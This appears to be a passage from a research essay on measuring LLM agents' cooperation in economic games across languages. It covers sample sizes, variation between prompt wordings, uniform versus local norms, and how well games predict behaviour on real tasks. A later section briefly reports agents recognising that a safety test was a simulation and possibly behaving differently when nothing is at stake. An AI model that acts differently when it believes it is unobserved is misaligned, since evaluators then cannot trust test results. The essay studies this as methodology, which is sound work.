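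Han and colleagues' experiment had 40 dyads in each condition, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.49 / 40) = 0.217, or about 22 points. The interval around the 10-point difference runs from −12 to +32, so the data do not show which language produces more cooperation. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 dyads per language.

Counting decisions instead of dyads would make the result look more precise than it is. Forty dyads make 800 decisions in ten rounds, and putting 800 into the formula gives a margin of 4.9 points. That would be right only if the decisions within a dyad were unrelated. The table shows how the margin depends on the correlation between them, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are all the same.

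| Correlation within a dyad | Margin with 40 dyads per language (points) | Dyads per language for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 15.7 | 396 |
| 1 | 21.7 | 753 |

Real play lies somewhere in between. Han and colleagues mostly report margins of error of 2 to 5 points for 200 games, which implies a margin of roughly 6 to 16 points for the difference between two groups of 40 games. A small pilot would let researchers estimate the correlation before they decide how many games to run.

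They should also calculate the chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. With 40 dyads per language and all-or-nothing play, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be statistically significant only about 15% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 385 dyads per language. Comparing eight languages with English creates eight chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this nearly doubles the number of dyads needed to detect the same difference.

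### How many wordings to write

Running more games can't make up for having only one prompt template per language. Each language needs several independently written versions of the prompt, and the difference between languages has to be larger than the variation between versions within a language would produce by chance.

The Punjabi bargaining experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives an idea of that spread. Across its four wordings, the acceptance rates for first offers had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Adding this spread, s, to the formula for k wordings per language, with n still the total number of dyads per language, gives

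1.96 × √{2s²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

For a spread of 8 points and 750 dyads per language, again with all-or-nothing play, the margins are as follows.

| Wordings per language | Dyads per wording | Margin on the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 150 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 37 or 38 | 7.0 |

With one wording per language, 750 dyads are hardly better than the 40 in the first calculation. With five wordings, the margin cannot fall below 9.9 points, however many games are run. Money for a larger experiment is therefore often better spent on translating more wordings than on running more games.

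In Han and colleagues' experiment, the gaps between English and Vietnamese were 18 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 for GPT-5.4 Nano, but each language had only one template. If wording mattered as much there as in the Punjabi games, the first gap would be well within the margin and the second right at its edge. This is only a rough guide, because the 8-point spread comes from older models and a different game. But nobody can rule out an effect that large until someone runs Han and colleagues' game with several templates per language.

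A permutation test avoids the need to estimate the spread. Researchers calculate the average cooperation rate for each wording, then reassign the wordings to the two languages in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Five wordings per language allow 252 arrangements, which is enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. At least four are needed, because three allow only 20 arrangements and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.10.

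Before running the final games, the researchers should publish a plan that fixes the wordings, the main comparison and the human group. NAAIMES advises adjusting prompts on one set of material and reporting results on another. For games, this means that a template tuned until the agents play sensibly should not count toward the final result.

### The same conduct everywhere or local norms

Even if we know from a test that agents play differently in two languages, we still have to decide whether they should. One possible aim is for an agent to behave the same way in every language, so that two people who pay for the same agent can expect it to defend their interests equally well. In the second-hand sales, a seller's agent gave up more for the same item when negotiating in Korean than in English, and few sellers would welcome that as cultural sensitivity. Uniform conduct also makes an agent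 more predictable to partners who use another language.

But the same act can mean different things in different places. A large gift creates a debt among the Au and Gnau, while an *osotua* gift among the Maasai does not. Vij and colleagues note that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would seem impolite. A single worldwide standard is not neutral either, because somebody has to choose it, and models already lean towards the values of a few rich countries.

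People may also expect different behavior from an agent than from each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using representative samples from the UK and the US with 2,658 people in total. Participants rated how socially appropriate it was for a person, or an LLM acting for a person, to make various decisions in the dictator and ultimatum games. They earned a bonus for choosing the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

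Participants judged offers in the dictator game less appropriate when they came from an LLM, although the most common response did not change. They also found it more acceptable to reject an ultimatum game offer from an LLM than one from a person, but they found a rejection by an LLM no less acceptable than a rejection by a person. So an agent that copied human offers exactly could still meet more disapproval and more refusals than a person would. The samples provide no evidence about other societies, but researchers could use the same method there to find out what people want from an agent, which they cannot learn from human play alone.

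The method also separates what people do from what they approve of. Antisocial punishment was common among students in Athens, but that doesn't show that people there approve of punishing someone for contributing. An agent trained to match the students' play could copy behaviour that its users condemn.

Even if they did approve, the harm would remain. In the 20-token game, an agent that spent 3 tokens on punishing a contributor in each of ten rounds would destroy 120 tokens, about as much as a mostly cooperative group earns in a whole round. Modelling the culture accurately does not justify this loss. An agent in such a group needs to know the local pattern so it can anticipate that its partners may punish generosity, but it can use this knowledge without punishing contributors itself.

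The most defensible aim is therefore a set of limits that hold in every language, with room for local variation within them. These limits would rule out paying to hurt people who contribute, breaking agreements, and representing some users less firmly than others. Politeness, the meaning of a gift, and the share that counts as fair could vary. The prompt's language is a poor guide to these local norms, since a Greek speaker may live in Melbourne, so the agent should learn them from the user or the setting.

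If the aim is uniform conduct, the testers have to show that any difference between languages is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, since a small experiment will usually fail to find one. With a limit of 5 points, true rates of 50% in both languages and all-or-nothing play, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,700 dyads per language, more than twice as many as a 5-point margin of error requires. For a limit of 10 points, about 430 are enough. These figures again account only for chance in play, not for differences between wordings. If the aim is local adaptation, the testers need the human data instead, and an agent passes if its differences between societies match those of the people it serves.

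### From games to deployed agents

Games are useful for finding language effects because they isolate the conflict between an agent's own interest and the group's. It is much less certain how well they predict an agent's behaviour on real tasks. For people, the cooperation measure in the 125-country survey agreed with behaviour such as blood donation. Nobody seems to have shown anything similar for LLM agents.

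There is good reason to expect a weak link. The cooperation rate in Han and colleagues' experiment changed when the units changed, so it may also change when the scenario is a purchasing department instead of a police interrogation.

Seah and colleagues think models may have greater safety problems when they act than when they converse. The highest pass rates in the institutes' test of agents were lower than those for the weakest category in their earlier test of conversations. However, the two tests used different models and topics, so they are not strictly comparable.

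Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that nothing is at stake. In the English part of that test, at least two of one model's runs and five of the other's showed signs that the agent had recognised the simulation. One of these agents invented personal data for a fake identity, as requested, while warning against doing so irresponsibly. A prisoner's dilemma is much easier to recognise than a fake website. If models recognise it more readily in English, because most textbooks on it are in English, the English result could be the least representative of how they behave when something is at stake.

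In workplace tasks, an agent can also fail in many more ways than by choosing Option A. Caciolai and colleagues found that agents working in languages other than English looked things up more and changed things less than they did in English. Their performance dropped mainly in using tools and writing final answers, not in reasoning about quantities. An agent that agrees to a joint order but fails to send its half harms its partner just as a defecting agent would, yet it would be scored as fully cooperative in a game.

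Testers could therefore reasonably use games to screen many languages with little effort and choose which ones to examine more closely. They would then put the same conflict into a realistic task. For instance, four agents that work for different departments of a company could share a fixed computing budget, with the tools, system prompt and translation software that the company will use in practice. Testers would record how much each agent takes, whether it keeps its agreements and whether a failure came from its choice or from a tool. They could also start by translating the part of Meta's test in which agents work together.

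Researchers could then test whether the game results predict behavior in the realistic task. Before running that task, they would use the results to record which languages they expect to show less cooperation, and by how much. If the predictions held for several models, games could replace much of the more expensive realistic testing. Otherwise, a model's good score in a Vietnamese prisoner's dilemma would not be evidence that it can be trusted with a Vietnamese customer's money.
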